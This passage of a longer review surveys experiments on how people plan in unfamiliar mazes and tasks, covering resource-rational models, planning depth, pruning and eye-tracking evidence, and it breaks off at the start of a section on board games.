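Ho and colleagues tested the theory with on-screen mazes that had black walls in the centre, forming a cross, and several blue obstacles. The start, the goal and the obstacles changed every time, so participants could not rely on a familiar route. In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles, and after each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation in the theory's prediction. The pattern also held when participants rated their awareness after planning a route but before moving, so they could not have noticed the obstacles merely by running into them.

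People might just remember whatever lies close to their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. Such an obstacle can matter because it blocks what would otherwise be a shortcut. Participants then saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Ho and colleagues also fitted a model that combined value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including visual features and several kinds of search. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

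Every maze had a new layout, so these experiments come closer to a novel task than the ones on pruning and subgoals. But they measured what people noticed, not how often omitting an obstacle led to a worse route. Memory is also an indirect measure, because people can consider an obstacle and then forget it. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find the right construal. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and making a plan for each would take far more work than planning once with all seven. People may learn from experience what they can usually ignore. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) suggests that someone who mostly drives in southern California may pay little attention to ice on the road.

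### Why did the visitor avoid the east corridor?

A visitor to a maze can have only one of two prizes. In the west, a short walk past a fountain leads to a prize of 5. In the east, a narrow doorway opens onto a corridor with a toll of 6 at its entrance and a prize of 20 at the far end, for a net gain of 14. The visitor goes west.

They may have imagined going through the doorway, reached the toll and stopped thinking about that route. They may have chosen the fountain as a subgoal and planned only from there. Or they may have taken the eastern wall to be solid, because the doorway was not part of the maze they had in mind. All three visitors would rather have 14 points than 5. The following changes should help to tell them apart:

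| Change or test | Pruned at the toll | Fountain as subgoal | Doorway left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the toll of 6 with three tolls of 2 | Goes east | Goes west | Goes west |
| Start the visitor in the east, far from the fountain | Goes west | Goes east | Goes west, unless they now notice the doorway |
| Light up the doorway | Goes west | Probably goes west | Goes east |
| Ask afterwards whether there was a doorway | Remembers it | May or may not remember it | Does not remember it |

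Splitting the toll keeps the total cost the same but removes the single large loss that triggers pruning. It should make no difference to someone who adds up the whole route, even if they weigh every loss more heavily than a gain. Moving the start makes the fountain a poor subgoal but leaves the toll in place. Lighting up the doorway changes neither the layout nor the rewards, so a visitor who then goes east had probably overlooked the doorway before. The memory test works best when visitors are asked about the doorway rather than the prize, because someone who noticed the doorway but stopped at the toll may know nothing about the rest of the corridor.

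Pauses could also indicate how far ahead a visitor has planned. A visitor who plans one fragment at a time should pause at the fountain to work out what to do next, while one who has planned the whole route can keep walking.

Real visitors may combine these shortcuts, as Huys and colleagues' participants did when they pruned within their fragments. A visitor may also dislike the east corridor, perhaps because it is dark. That visitor would remember the doorway and keep going west after all three changes.

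## Choosing how much to think: the resource-rational account

A person planning a route through a new maze might take shortcuts, such as looking only a few steps ahead, dropping a path once it leads to a large loss, heading for a landmark or ignoring some of the walls. Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people plan in the way that best balances the quality of the decision against the time and effort of thinking. If it is right, an observer who knows the task and how much time and effort thinking takes can predict which shortcut the person will use and how far they will take it.

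Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, trace the idea to two sources. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a rational way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. It can therefore be rational to take the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Computer scientists later defined a "bounded-optimal" program as one that performs at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to people. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, give a formal definition, which in simplified notation is

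h* = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h] }

The maximum runs over every strategy h the person's brain can carry out, and u is how much the person values the result. Both terms are averages over the situations the person might be facing, so the best strategy can still go badly wrong in a particular maze. Correa and colleagues' theory of subgoals and Ho and colleagues' theory of construals are based on the same trade-off between how well a plan works and the effort of making it. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) is a book-length treatment of the account.

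### Does another look pay?

Planning is itself a sequential task, because each thought affects what is worth thinking about next. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, therefore describe it with a second Markov decision process, the metalevel decision process. Its states are beliefs, meaning what the person currently knows about the rewards. Its actions are computations, such as working out what a certain cell contains, together with the option to stop thinking and act. The transition probabilities give the chance of each thing a computation might reveal. Every computation costs λ, and stopping pays the expected value of the plan that looks best at that moment:

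Q(b, stop) = expected value of the best plan under belief b

Q(b, c) = −λ + E[max Q(b′, c′)]

Here b′ is the belief after computation c, and the maximum is taken over everything the person could do next, including stopping. An optimal planner always takes the option with the highest Q.

Suppose a visitor can see a prize of 4 at the end of the left passage. Around a corner in the right passage is a prize that is equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10. The right passage is worth 0 on average, so without more thought the visitor goes left and gets 4. If they first work out what is around the corner, perhaps by studying a map, they will go right for a 5 or a 10 and left otherwise. Their average reward rises to (4 + 4 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 5.75. The extra thought adds 1.75, so it is worthwhile if the visitor values the time and effort it takes at less than that.

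Now suppose the left prize is 10, and the right passage has two hidden prizes in a row, each with the same four possible values. Checking only the first cannot improve the choice, because even a 10 there only makes the two passages equal. Checking both can, because they might total 15 or 20. Checking the second raises the average payoff from 10 to 13.75 if the first is 10, and to 11.25 if the first is 5. If the first is negative, the visitor should stop. With λ = 0.5, this plan has an average gain of 1.25 and an average cost of 0.75, so the first look is worth taking. A visitor who judged each look only by its immediate benefit would never start. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) identifies this dependence on later computations as the difference between planning and simply picking a strategy.

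### A spider, a web and 48 rivals

People's choices reveal little about which computations produced them. In one task that Callaway's team used, a person can take only eight routes but can consider the locations in more than 2.7 billion orders. The team therefore used a method called Mouselab-MDP to make the computations visible. It extends Mouselab, an older method in which people click on a table to reveal the payoffs of gambles. Felso's spider task, which measured how hard people find it to think ahead, is a version of Mouselab-MDP.

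In 2022 the team published four experiments using this approach. The first had 95 participants, who each guided a spider through 25 webs. A route took three moves, and each location on it held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability. The points stayed hidden until the participant clicked on the location, and each click brought a three-second delay, which represented the effort of thinking. Participants could click only on locations next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, so they had to plan forwards. They could stop clicking and move whenever they liked.

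The team compared the clicks with those of an optimal planner and of 48 heuristic planners. The heuristic planners used one of three search orders:

- Breadth-first search checks every possible first step, then every second step, and so on.
- Depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another.
- Best-first search continues with whichever route currently looks best.

Each of the three search orders could come with any combination of four ways to save effort, which makes 3 × 2⁴ = 48 planners. The four were satisficing, which here means stopping once a route is good enough; a relative stopping rule, which stops the search once the best route is far enough ahead of the second best; pruning; and a depth limit.

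In this web, optimal planning looks much like best-first search. The optimal planner clicked on a currently best path between 74.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click. Participants did so 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The theory also predicts that people with a lower cost of clicking should follow best-first search less closely. When the cost is high, it makes sense to settle for a moderately good route, and the path that currently looks best is the most likely to become one. When the cost is low, it makes sense to keep looking for an exceptional route, which may be easier to find among the unexplored ones. As predicted, participants who clicked more followed best-first search less closely.

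Participants also stopped planning for roughly the right reasons. Their decisions to stop, like the optimal planner's, depended on how good the best route was and, more strongly, on its lead over the second-best route. But the lead had nearly five times as much influence as the route's own value on the optimal planner's decisions, and only about twice as much on the participants'.

The optimal model best fitted 45 participants, a version of best-first search best fitted 41, and other models best fitted the remaining 9. Across all the clicks, the optimal model predicted better than any alternative. The near-tie in participant counts is unsurprising, because best-first search earned almost as much as optimal planning in this web. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people use an efficient strategy than that they use the optimal one.

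In an earlier experiment by Callaway and colleagues, each click reduced a participant's score by one point. Among the 51 participants analyzed, 45% of computations were suboptimal, but the computations they chose achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value, so most mistakes lost little value. Of the departures from the optimal strategy, 28.3% were stopping too early, 6.3% were stopping too late, and the rest were clicking in the wrong place. Participants' scores averaged about 70% of the optimal planner's. In 98.6% of rounds, they took the best route given what they had revealed, so nearly all their losses came from what they had not looked at. The Boltzmann model instead attributes errors to the final choice.

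### Moving the big rewards

If people adapt their planning to the task, they should search differently when the location of the important rewards changes. The second of the four experiments tested this with 298 people and a web of four separate paths, each five steps long. For the first group, large gains and losses could appear only on the first step of each path, which makes breadth-first search close to optimal. For the second group, they could appear only on the last step, which favours depth-first search. In this version, most locations held 1 or −1, but each path ended in either 20 or −40. For the third group, every location had the same range of rewards, which favours best-first search.

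In each group, the search order that suited the web predicted participants' clicks better than the other two. After clicking on a first step, participants tended to try another path when the large rewards came early, and to continue along the same path when they came late. The comparison of search orders left out depth limits, because they allow the other two orders to imitate breadth-first search. When the team compared all the models, the optimal one performed best in the first two groups, but best-first search with a relative stopping rule performed best in the third.

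The third experiment let 291 people click anywhere from the start. In one version, the range of possible rewards tripled with each step. Participants usually began by checking the ends of the paths, as the optimal planner did, so they did not neglect distant outcomes. The team suggest that the participants were more far-sighted than people often are in everyday life because they had practised intensively and received immediate, reliable feedback.

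When the rewards had the same range everywhere, however, participants strongly preferred to click in the order the spider would travel. The location they clicked had an already revealed predecessor 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. This forward-search bias lowered their scores only slightly, because a planner that only searches forwards scores almost as well as the optimal model. The bias may also be sensible outside the laboratory. In an unfamiliar place, people often have to imagine following a route to find out where it leads, and it is usually easier to imagine an action's effects than an outcome's possible causes.

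The last experiment replaced the web with a road trip. Acting as travel agents, 93 people tried to find a cheap route between two cities on an island. A night's hotel cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and participants had to type a city's name to see its price. The optimal model predicted their searches best, but only after the researchers added a forward-search bias. Without that bias, breadth-first search predicted them better. Participants skipped ahead in 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to do so when it was more useful.

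### First attempts and practice

Participants in the main experiments had read instructions, completed practice rounds and learned how the rewards were distributed, which is more help than someone in a novel task has had. In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) looked at how planning changes from one round to the next. They used a web like Felso's, where each click carries a fee and the largest rewards are at the edge. The optimal strategy is to check the end points first and stop as soon as the highest possible reward appears.

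The team had identified 79 strategies by examining click sequences one at a time. They then used Bayes' rule to infer which strategy a person was using in each round. In tests on simulated people, this method found the right strategy 80% of the time. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder later automated the identification of strategies in *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (2023). Their program found only four strategies, but these covered about half of the relevant cases.

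At first, people most often clicked very little or not at all, or checked only the first steps. With practice, those who received no feedback gradually moved towards checking the end points. They got there in many different ways, and some never did. About 7% of this group planned very little throughout.

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used the metalevel decision process to build a tutor for a similar web. After each click, the tutor showed which click would have been better and imposed a delay that depended on how bad the mistake was. In later rounds without the tutor, people it had trained clicked an end point first 97.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for people who had only practised. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal, the trained group scored 94.4 and the practice group scored 77.0.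 Telling people which moves they should have made, without commenting on their clicks, did not help. The training also carried over to a flight-planning task with five steps, where the scores were 74.6 and 57.5.

The untrained participants had the same web, the same fee and presumably similar mental abilities, so their lower scores probably came from not having found the better strategy rather than from a higher cost of thinking. Lieder (2020) also reports evidence that people in a new environment gradually learn to use their time and mental resources more rationally. Resource rationality may therefore predict what people do after practice better than what they do on their first attempt. A newcomer who considers only the next step may be using a strategy they would abandon ten rounds later.

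### Running a farm on an alien planet

The webs are small, and nothing in them changes except the spider's position. Prystawski and colleagues used a more complex task, in which participants ran a farm on an alien planet and had ten rounds to bring five measures of its condition to target levels. They could adjust several inputs, such as nutrients and pesticides. Each input could affect more than one measure, and the measures also affected one another. The screen showed all the connections and their strengths, so a perfect planner could have calculated the best sequence of inputs.

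The score combined the final distance from the target with the resources used, and lower was better. The median participant scored 116.0, far worse than the optimal model's 4.7, even though the analysis covered only the 111 of 180 recruits who passed the attention checks and did not report misunderstanding the task. Participants also had to get close to a target in a practice season before the main task.

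Prystawski and colleagues then tested models with limited planning, limited attention or both. The limited planner looks one round ahead and makes whatever change brings the farm closest to the target in that round. The planner with limited attention looks ahead to the end but ignores some connections to save effort. Limited planning alone best described an estimated 36% of people, limited attention alone 27%, and the two versions with both limits 29%. The optimal model best described about 1%.

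Participants' behaviour showed signs of both limits. They typically changed two inputs per round, whereas the optimal model changed four. The size of their changes also varied much more from round to round than the optimal model's, as expected of a one-step planner, which makes large changes when the farm is far from the target and small ones when it is close. The optimal model spreads its effort evenly. The model with both limits also predicted that participants would find some starting situations easier than others, but they did about equally well in both kinds.

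The participants on this farm had been given the targets and earned a bonus for reaching them, so limited attention is a more plausible reason for leaving an input alone than indifference to the measures it affects.

### Can a thinking cost explain anything?

Almost any careless choice would look rational if the assumed penalty for thinking were large enough. If a researcher can set that penalty after seeing the behaviour, the theory may be impossible to refute.

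For the web experiments, this worry is only partly justified. Apart from the settings for random error, the optimal model had one adjustable number per person, the cost of a click. The heuristic models had between three and nine adjustable numbers. The team fitted every model to some of a person's rounds and tested it on the others, so flexibility alone could not give a model the best score. Adjusting the click cost also cannot make the optimal model fit every pattern. It changes how much the optimal planner clicks, but no single cost would lead it to search the three webs in the second experiment in the same order. The original model did fail to account for the forward-search bias.

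The team's response to that failure is harder to defend. They added the bias to the model and suggested that searching out of order might carry its own mental cost. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a theory that gains a new cost after each failure will eventually fit any result. A better approach is to measure or manipulate the cost separately, as Felso did by imposing depth costs on participants.

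The farm experiment has a related weakness. Prystawski and colleagues assumed that the limited planner could look only one round ahead, rather than deriving this limit from the effort planning takes. The model's success suggests that many participants planned a short way ahead, but it does not show that doing so was the best use of their minds. Rahnev, in *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, distinguishes resource-rational analysis as a method for building models from the claim that people really are resource-rational, and the method can be productive even if the claim is false.

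### Who decides how to think?

The metalevel problem is usually harder than the original one. The small web in the first experiment has 16 hidden rewards, but its metalevel process has more than four billion possible states. If people had to solve that problem before planning a three-move route, they would save no effort. They might also need to decide how long to spend on the metalevel problem, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

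The definition of bounded optimality avoids the endless regress because the optimal strategy is the one that would do best among those the brain can run, whether or not the brain itself compares them. Evolution or experience could have selected the strategy. A person can use it without knowing why it is efficient, just as they can catch a ball without solving equations of motion.

This does not explain how people find good strategies so quickly. One suggestion is that they choose each computation by its immediate benefit, which is much easier to work out. But in the web experiments, a planner that did this generally earned less than the optimal planner and predicted people's clicks poorly. Another suggestion is that people learn which thoughts tend to help, just as they learn which actions do. The changes that Jain's team observed fit this idea, but Callaway's team acknowledge that nobody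 yet understands how such learning can be so fast. Learning of this kind also helps little in the first few minutes of a task unless people can carry over a strategy from a similar one.

### Clicks and glances

People rarely plan by clicking, which is slow and deliberate and leaves the reward on the screen, so participants don't have to remember it. Both features could make planning more orderly than it is in people's heads. Callaway's team replied that their first experiment reproduced earlier results from people's choices alone, including the tendency to leave a path after a large loss. They also argued that the forward-search bias must have come from outside the task, because the task did not reward it.

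However, Callaway, Yu and Mattar concede in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* (2024) that making people click probably leads to different strategies than they would use in everyday life, so they tracked 28 students' eye movements instead. Eleven locations appeared in random positions around a circle, with arrows showing the possible moves. Each reward was visible only while a student looked at it. The rewards and connections changed every round, and students had 15 seconds to plan and move.

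These students appear to have planned much less well than the people in the web experiments. They earned 75% of the possible points, barely more than the 73% they would have earned by always taking the largest next reward. Before their first move, they looked at each location one step away an average of 1.55 times, but at each location five steps away only 0.26 times. They became gradually less likely to continue along a path as it got longer, without the sharp cut-off that a strict depth limit would produce. Bad rewards made them only slightly more likely to abandon a path. Their search combined features of best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that repeatedly simulates routes from the current position.

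Apart from the difference in clicking, the eye-tracking task also had a time limit, a scrambled layout and a greater demand on memory, any of which could explain the shallower search. Whatever the explanation, one result matters for reward inference. Later rewards had only 57% as much influence on the students' choices as immediate ones, which looks like steep discounting. When the analysis counted only the rewards that students had looked at, the figure rose to 94%. The students seem to have cared about later rewards nearly as much as immediate ones, but often didn't look at them.

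### Good heuristics without an optimum

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues also believe that people use simple strategies suited to their environment. Their theory, ecological rationality, also builds on Simon's work, but they reject optimality as the standard. To calculate the best strategy, a researcher needs to know all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and outside the laboratory people often know none of these. Instead, they propose specific heuristics and study where each one works. They also point out that a simple rule can take less effort than a complicated one and be more accurate, for example because it is less likely to mistake chance patterns in a small amount of data for real ones.

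Supporters of resource rationality can accept that last point. Their definition favours good results and low effort, so it favours a heuristic that is both simpler and more accurate. They can also sometimes derive the heuristics that the other school proposed. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a program that searched for the best strategies for choosing between gambles. The program found Take-The-Best, a favourite of Gigerenzer's, in which a person considers only what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome. It also rediscovered the more laborious strategy of weighing every payoff by its probability. An experiment with over 2,300 people tested the program's predictions. Prystawski and colleagues regard the two schools as compatible, since their own models of the farm are simple strategies adapted to a particular environment.

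The web experiments somewhat favor resource rationality. The optimal model predicted people's planning better than every combination of heuristics in seven of the eight environments, and it still did so in six when the team gave the heuristic models more sophisticated stopping rules. Gigerenzer's school could reply that the team chose which heuristics to include, and that people may use a simple rule nobody has thought of.

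They could also object that the experimenters could compare participants with an optimal strategy because they had designed the webs and told participants what rewards to expect. A person entering an unfamiliar maze may not know how large the prizes are, how far the passages go or whether the doors lock. To calculate the best way for that person to plan, a researcher must first decide what the person ought to expect. If the person expects long passages to be empty, looking only a few steps ahead may be sensible, even if the best prize is at the far end.

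## Mazes and maps people have not seen before

The spider in Callaway and colleagues' experiments crossed the same kind of web in every round. Spatial tasks with a new layout each time are closer to the situation of someone who has just entered a maze. They also help determine whether such a person is truly myopic, considering only the next outcome, or just has a short planning depth.

### Searching for a hidden exit

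In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Marta Kryven and four co-authors use the Maze Search Task to study how people plan. Participants look down on a grid of walls, corridors and several black areas, called rooms. One black tile hides an exit, and every black tile is equally likely to hide it. When the participant's character reaches a spot with a clear line of sight into a room, all of that room's tiles come into view at once. The goal is to reach the exit in as few steps as possible, so participants need to choose a good order in which to look into the rooms.

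The optimal planner gives each room i an expected cost in steps:

C(i) = sᵢ + pᵢeᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · min C(j)

Here sᵢ is the number of steps to the spot from which the room becomes visible, pᵢ is the chance that the exit is there, and eᵢ is the average number of steps left if it is. If the exit is not there, the walker goes on to the best remaining room j. The limited-horizon planner multiplies the last term by a discount factor γ. As in Huys and colleagues' model of pruning, the discount can represent a person who may stop thinking at any point, so the planner has no cut-off after a fixed number of rooms. Other planners misjudge probabilities, count tiles only roughly or sample a few possible routes. The one-step rules consider only the next room and send the walker to the nearest, the largest or the one with the best balance of distance and size.

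Choices in all these models are noisy and follow the Boltzmann formula, with each step counted as a negative reward and 1/τ in place of beta. The noisy optimal planner therefore represents the standard assumption of reward inference, and the experiments tested that assumption in mazes participants had never seen.

The first experiment had 116 participants and 40 mazes. Twenty-three of the mazes had just two rooms, with the larger one farther away, and going to the larger room first was at least as good as starting with the smaller. The team chose this design because people in pilot tests went to the nearer room more often than the optimal planner did. The limited-horizon planner predicted participants' choices best. Averaged over about 6,000 decisions, it gave their actual choices about 14% more probability than the optimal planner did, but less than 1% more than the best one-step rule did.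 The narrow lead over the rule is to be expected, since two-room mazes leave little to plan.

One maze separates the models more clearly. Two rooms are each five steps away and contain six tiles, but one is compact and the other is long. Suppose the exit, once visible, is on average 1.5 steps away in the compact room and 3.5 in the long one, and that going from one room to the other takes ten steps. The expected cost is 12.5 steps whether the search starts with the compact room (5 + 0.75 + 6.75) or the long one (5 + 1.75 + 5.75). The optimal planner and the rules based on distance and size therefore predict no preference. With γ = 0.5, the third term halves and the costs become 9.1 and 9.6, so the limited-horizon planner predicts that people will start with the compact room. In the experiment, 71% of participants started there, and 68% did when the same maze was rotated.

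The second experiment used 23 mazes with four to ten rooms each. The first rooms a walker could choose were equally large and equally far away. They differed only in what the walker could reach afterwards, so a one-step rule could not distinguish between them. With 100 participants, planning models now beat the best rule by about 4% per decision. The planning model in that comparison assumed that people misjudge probabilities, not that they have a short horizon. The paper does not identify a best model overall, but it argues for a limited horizon, partly because only a discount explains the preference for the compact room.

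A discount could also mean that participants cared less about later steps, although their instructions and bonus gave them no reason to. The timing of their moves in the second experiment gives some evidence that the discount reflects planning instead. People with a γ nearer to 1 took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as if they had planned more of the route in advance. The predicted difference in first-move time between the two extremes of γ was about half a second. This analysis seems to have treated each person's decisions as independent observations, which would make the link look more certain than it is.

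### Differences between searchers

Kryven, Yu and colleagues give more detail on individuals in *Adventures of human planners in Maze Search Task*, which appears to cover the same 40-maze experiment. A planning model with both a discount and distorted probabilities best described a quarter of participants, the largest share. The one-step rule that balances distance and size was second, with about a fifth. *Planning ahead in spatial search* likewise reports that six of eight strategies each fitted some people. "Myopic" therefore accurately describes only a minority of searchers.

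About half the participants said afterwards that they had gone to the closest room first. A myopic person might do this, but a planner that discounts future rewards often does too, so the participants' descriptions don't show whether they were planning ahead.

Participants took an average of 459 steps over the whole experiment, compared with 414 for the optimal planner. They also did slightly worse than the simple rule of always opening the largest room, which would have taken 437 steps and which hardly any of them seemed to follow.

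When Kryven and colleagues added the discount to the optimal planner, the median estimate of τ fell from 2.0 to 0.95, so beta roughly doubled. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because discounting also changes the gaps between the costs. Still, some of the apparent random error in the Boltzmann model was probably a consistent preference for nearby rooms. The median γ was 0.88, a fairly mild discount that left the second room in a plan with 88% of its weight and the fifth with about 60%.

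### Puzzles that require a deeper plan

If people planned to a fixed depth, an observer could measure it once and apply it everywhere. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, tested whether people do. Participants used a phone app to draw a path through a grid that collected every "gem" without passing through the same point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 grids and earned more points for finishing sooner. They could backtrack if they got stuck. They saw the whole grid from the start, and no grid appeared twice.

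Depth means the number of gems a person plans to collect before thinking again. Suppose the nearest gem is at a dead end and the rest are the other way. A player who always heads for the nearest gem enters the dead end and cannot get out without crossing their own path. The team wrote a planner that finds the shortest path through n gems, follows it and then plans the next n. A problem's required depth was the smallest n with which this planner could ever solve it. Required depths ranged from 1 to 8 across the 90 problems.

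To estimate how deeply participants planned, the team counted the gems each participant collected before first backtracking, reasoning that these moves reflect the initial plan. They ran each of the eight planners 500 times on every problem and checked which one made the participants' counts most likely. In all eight groups of problems, the planner with the minimum depth required was most often the best fit. A planner that adjusted its depth in this way also described behaviour better than any planner with a fixed depth.

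The evidence that people adjust their planning depth is weaker than it first appears. By construction, a planner below the required depth can never collect all the gems, so every participant who solves a problem without backtracking counts against the shallower planners. It is more informative that deeper planners also fitted worse. When the team let the planners make occasional random moves, however, the fit improved considerably. The minimum-depth planner was still most often the best fit within each group, but across all the problems the adjusting planner was no longer distinguishable from one that always planned eight gems ahead. That planner considers the entire problem, because no grid had more than eight gems. The results are therefore also compatible with people trying to plan everything and slipping, especially since the best-fitting rate of random moves rose with the depth a problem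 required. Even then, slips that ignored the value of the moves fitted better than errors that followed the Boltzmann formula.

It is also unclear how people could choose the right depth before solving the puzzle. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that they may judge it from the general look of the grid, or start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works. The analysis covers the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 problems, and they may be more willing to plan than most people.

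Between gems, participants preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when this meant a detour. Of seven measures that the team used to predict which points people would pass through, whether a point lay on a shortest path was the worst, behind random choice. Staying where many routes meet is a sensible precaution for someone who has not planned the whole path, because it makes getting trapped less likely.

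### Where people look before they set off

Eye movements provide evidence about planning that doesn't depend on people's moves. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026), 34 people in virtual reality viewed a map from above for 15 seconds. The map then disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to steer a boat through the landscape, seen from just behind the boat. Each of the 33 maps marked three or six possible goals, only two of which were real.

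Participants' eyes first jumped widely between landmarks, then settled on a narrower area near the route they later took. Bottlenecks, where opening or blocking a single tile would change the best routes most, best predicted where participants looked. Gordon and colleagues interpret the shift from wide to narrow looking as planning in layers, with a rough outline first and the details afterwards.

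To estimate planning depth, the researchers compared each person's gaze on a map with the shortest paths through one, two, three and four possible goals, and took the closest match. The most common match was three goals. Among the best-performing third of participants, the closest match was three or four goals 81% of the time, compared with 74% in the worst-performing third. Deeper plans were associated with better results only on the most complicated maps, which had more forks or more places where a goal might come into view. On simple maps, a greedier approach worked as well.

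These figures need some caution, because the gaze of someone who looks all over the map will match a longer path whether or not they planned one. Greater depth here also means planning for the possibility that a spot is empty, since there were only two real goals and no need to plan for a third or fourth otherwise. Perhaps the clearest difference between good and poor performers was in what they looked at early on. Poor performers spent more time on the first fork, while good performers were quicker to find the place from which they could tell where all the goals were.

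### At least three steps on a potato farm

In the tasks so far, participants knew the rules and could see the layout. In *Adaptive planning in human search* (Krusche, Schulz and colleagues, 2018), 168 participants had more to find out. They moved a farmer around an endless grid, where each tile could yield one potato. The chance of a potato was the quality of the tile's row multiplied by the quality of its column. Players didn't know these qualities at first, but they could estimate them from the colour of the soil and the size of the plants, and their estimates improved as they explored.

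Players completed five open maps with 100 moves each, then eight maps with eight moves each. Each eight-move map offered a nearby, almost certain reward and a richer patch at the edge of the screen. The most common route on every type of map led to the richer patch, which a strictly myopic player would have skipped. People scored higher when water blocked some routes, perhaps because they had fewer to consider.

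The team compared planning models that simulate 10,000 random sequences of two, three, four or five moves. Sequences of three moves predicted choices better than sequences of two, and four or five did no better than three. No participant was best described by a model that repeats whatever has paid off, without planning. Most participants also seemed to simplify how they learned from imagined moves. For 104 of them, the best model kept one guess about the rows and columns fixed throughout each simulated sequence, while for the other 64 it revised the guess after every simulated harvest.

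Krusche and colleagues conclude only that people look at least three steps ahead. They did not test models that looked more than five steps ahead, because the five-step model already took about two days on a cluster of 64 computers. The screen may also have affected the result, since it showed a seven-by-seven grid of tiles with the farmer in the middle, so players could see three tiles in a straight line in each direction.

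### Repeated parts and equal paths

*Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) adapts the Maze Search Task to mazes made of repeated units. The 30 participants tended to search one unit completely before moving to the next, even where the route with the fewest expected steps cut across units. A model that plans a search for one unit and reuses it predicted their paths better than the optimal planner or a limited-horizon planner.

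Planning in repeated units can greatly reduce the number of options a person has to compare. A person can search twelve rooms in about 479 million orders. If the rooms form four identical units of three, the person can compare just the 6 orders within a unit and the 24 orders of the units. They may plan all the way to the far side of the maze, but in coarse pieces. A model that limits people only by a short planning horizon would misdescribe them, which is a problem for any attempt to reduce human limits to a single depth.

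*Structurally Guided Task Decomposition in Spatial Navigation Tasks* (He, Correa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people prefer a route because it is easier to plan. Each maze had two mirror-image paths of equal length to the goal, but one half of the maze had more branches to consider. In one example, both paths took 26 steps, but a standard search program had to examine 53 cells to plan one and 63 to plan the other.

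In their first maze, 42.5% of the 40 participants took the path that was easier to plan, and in their twelfth, 67.5% did. With so few participants, the first figure is consistent with chance, so they showed no sign of preferring the easier path at first and seem to have acquired the preference with practice. The Boltzmann model with no penalty for thinking predicts an even split in every maze, because both paths are equally good.

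### The estimates side by side

| Task | What was unfamiliar | Estimated depth | Rivals that predicted worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze Search Task | Layout, position of the exit | No fixed depth; each further room loses about 12% of its weight | Noisy optimal planning; one-step rules, narrowly in the first experiment |
| Gem grids | Layout | 1 to 8 gems, usually the minimum needed | Every fixed depth, except depth 8 once planners could slip |
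| Boat in virtual reality | Layout, which goals were real | Most often 3 possible goals | Paths through fewer or more goals |
| Potato farm | Quality of rows and columns | At least 3 moves | Two-move planning; repeating past successes |
| Mazes with repeated units | Layout | One unit at a time | Optimal and limited-horizon planners |
| Two equal paths | Layout | Not estimated | An even split, after practice |

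The tasks measure planning depth in different units. Reaching one gem may take several moves, so a person who plans three gems ahead could be looking ten steps ahead, while three moves on the potato farm cover only three tiles. The tasks also differ in what counts as unfamiliar. Nearly all of them changed the layout but kept the rules the same, and participants usually had a few practice rounds. The results therefore apply more to people who know how mazes work and face a new one than to people who don't yet know what the doors do.

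### Too easy to show a limit

People looked nearly optimal when they could see the whole layout and a single goal. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, which used mazes like those Ho and colleagues used to study which obstacles people notice, participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and within nine moves of the best path. Such mazes can help researchers study what people pay attention to, but they are of little use for measuring planning depth, because planners with quite different limits would all do well. An observer who tested the Boltzmann model only on these mazes might conclude that it describes people accurately.

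Other tasks can also fail to reveal limits in people's planning. A two-room maze cannot distinguish someone who plans two rooms ahead from someone who could plan ten. Players can solve some grids by going to the nearest gem, without any deeper plan, and participants' success on these stayed stable even as the grids grew. In He and colleagues' mazes, neither path was a mistake, so people's choices could not show whether avoiding mental effort ever leads them to take a worse route.

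People's use of simple rules was most visible when they already knew a route that worked. In 1946, the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route to food and then offered them many new paths. The rats chose the one that led most directly to the food. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* put people in a virtual copy of that maze. In three experiments, they followed the route they had learned or walked towards a light instead of taking the best path.

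*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) found that people also tend to keep using old routes in grid worlds. After people had learned one path, a shortcut opened to a new goal. Ordinary planning programs reached the new goals about as reliably as people did, but one kind of search reused the old path 39% of the time and another never did, both significantly less often than people. The paper proposes that people work out routes to other nearby goals while still pursuing the first, and later use the stored routes without planning again.

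## Games played for the first time, and after practice

In most of the maze experiments, people knew the rules and only the layout was new. With board games, researchers can also change the rules, and players have to anticipate an opponent. The results of two large studies of such games seem to conflict on how far people look ahead. In one, a model that looked one step ahead best described people playing a game for the first time. In the other, people had more practice at a similar game, and the models that best fitted them looked four to six steps ahead.

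### A single match of an unfamiliar game

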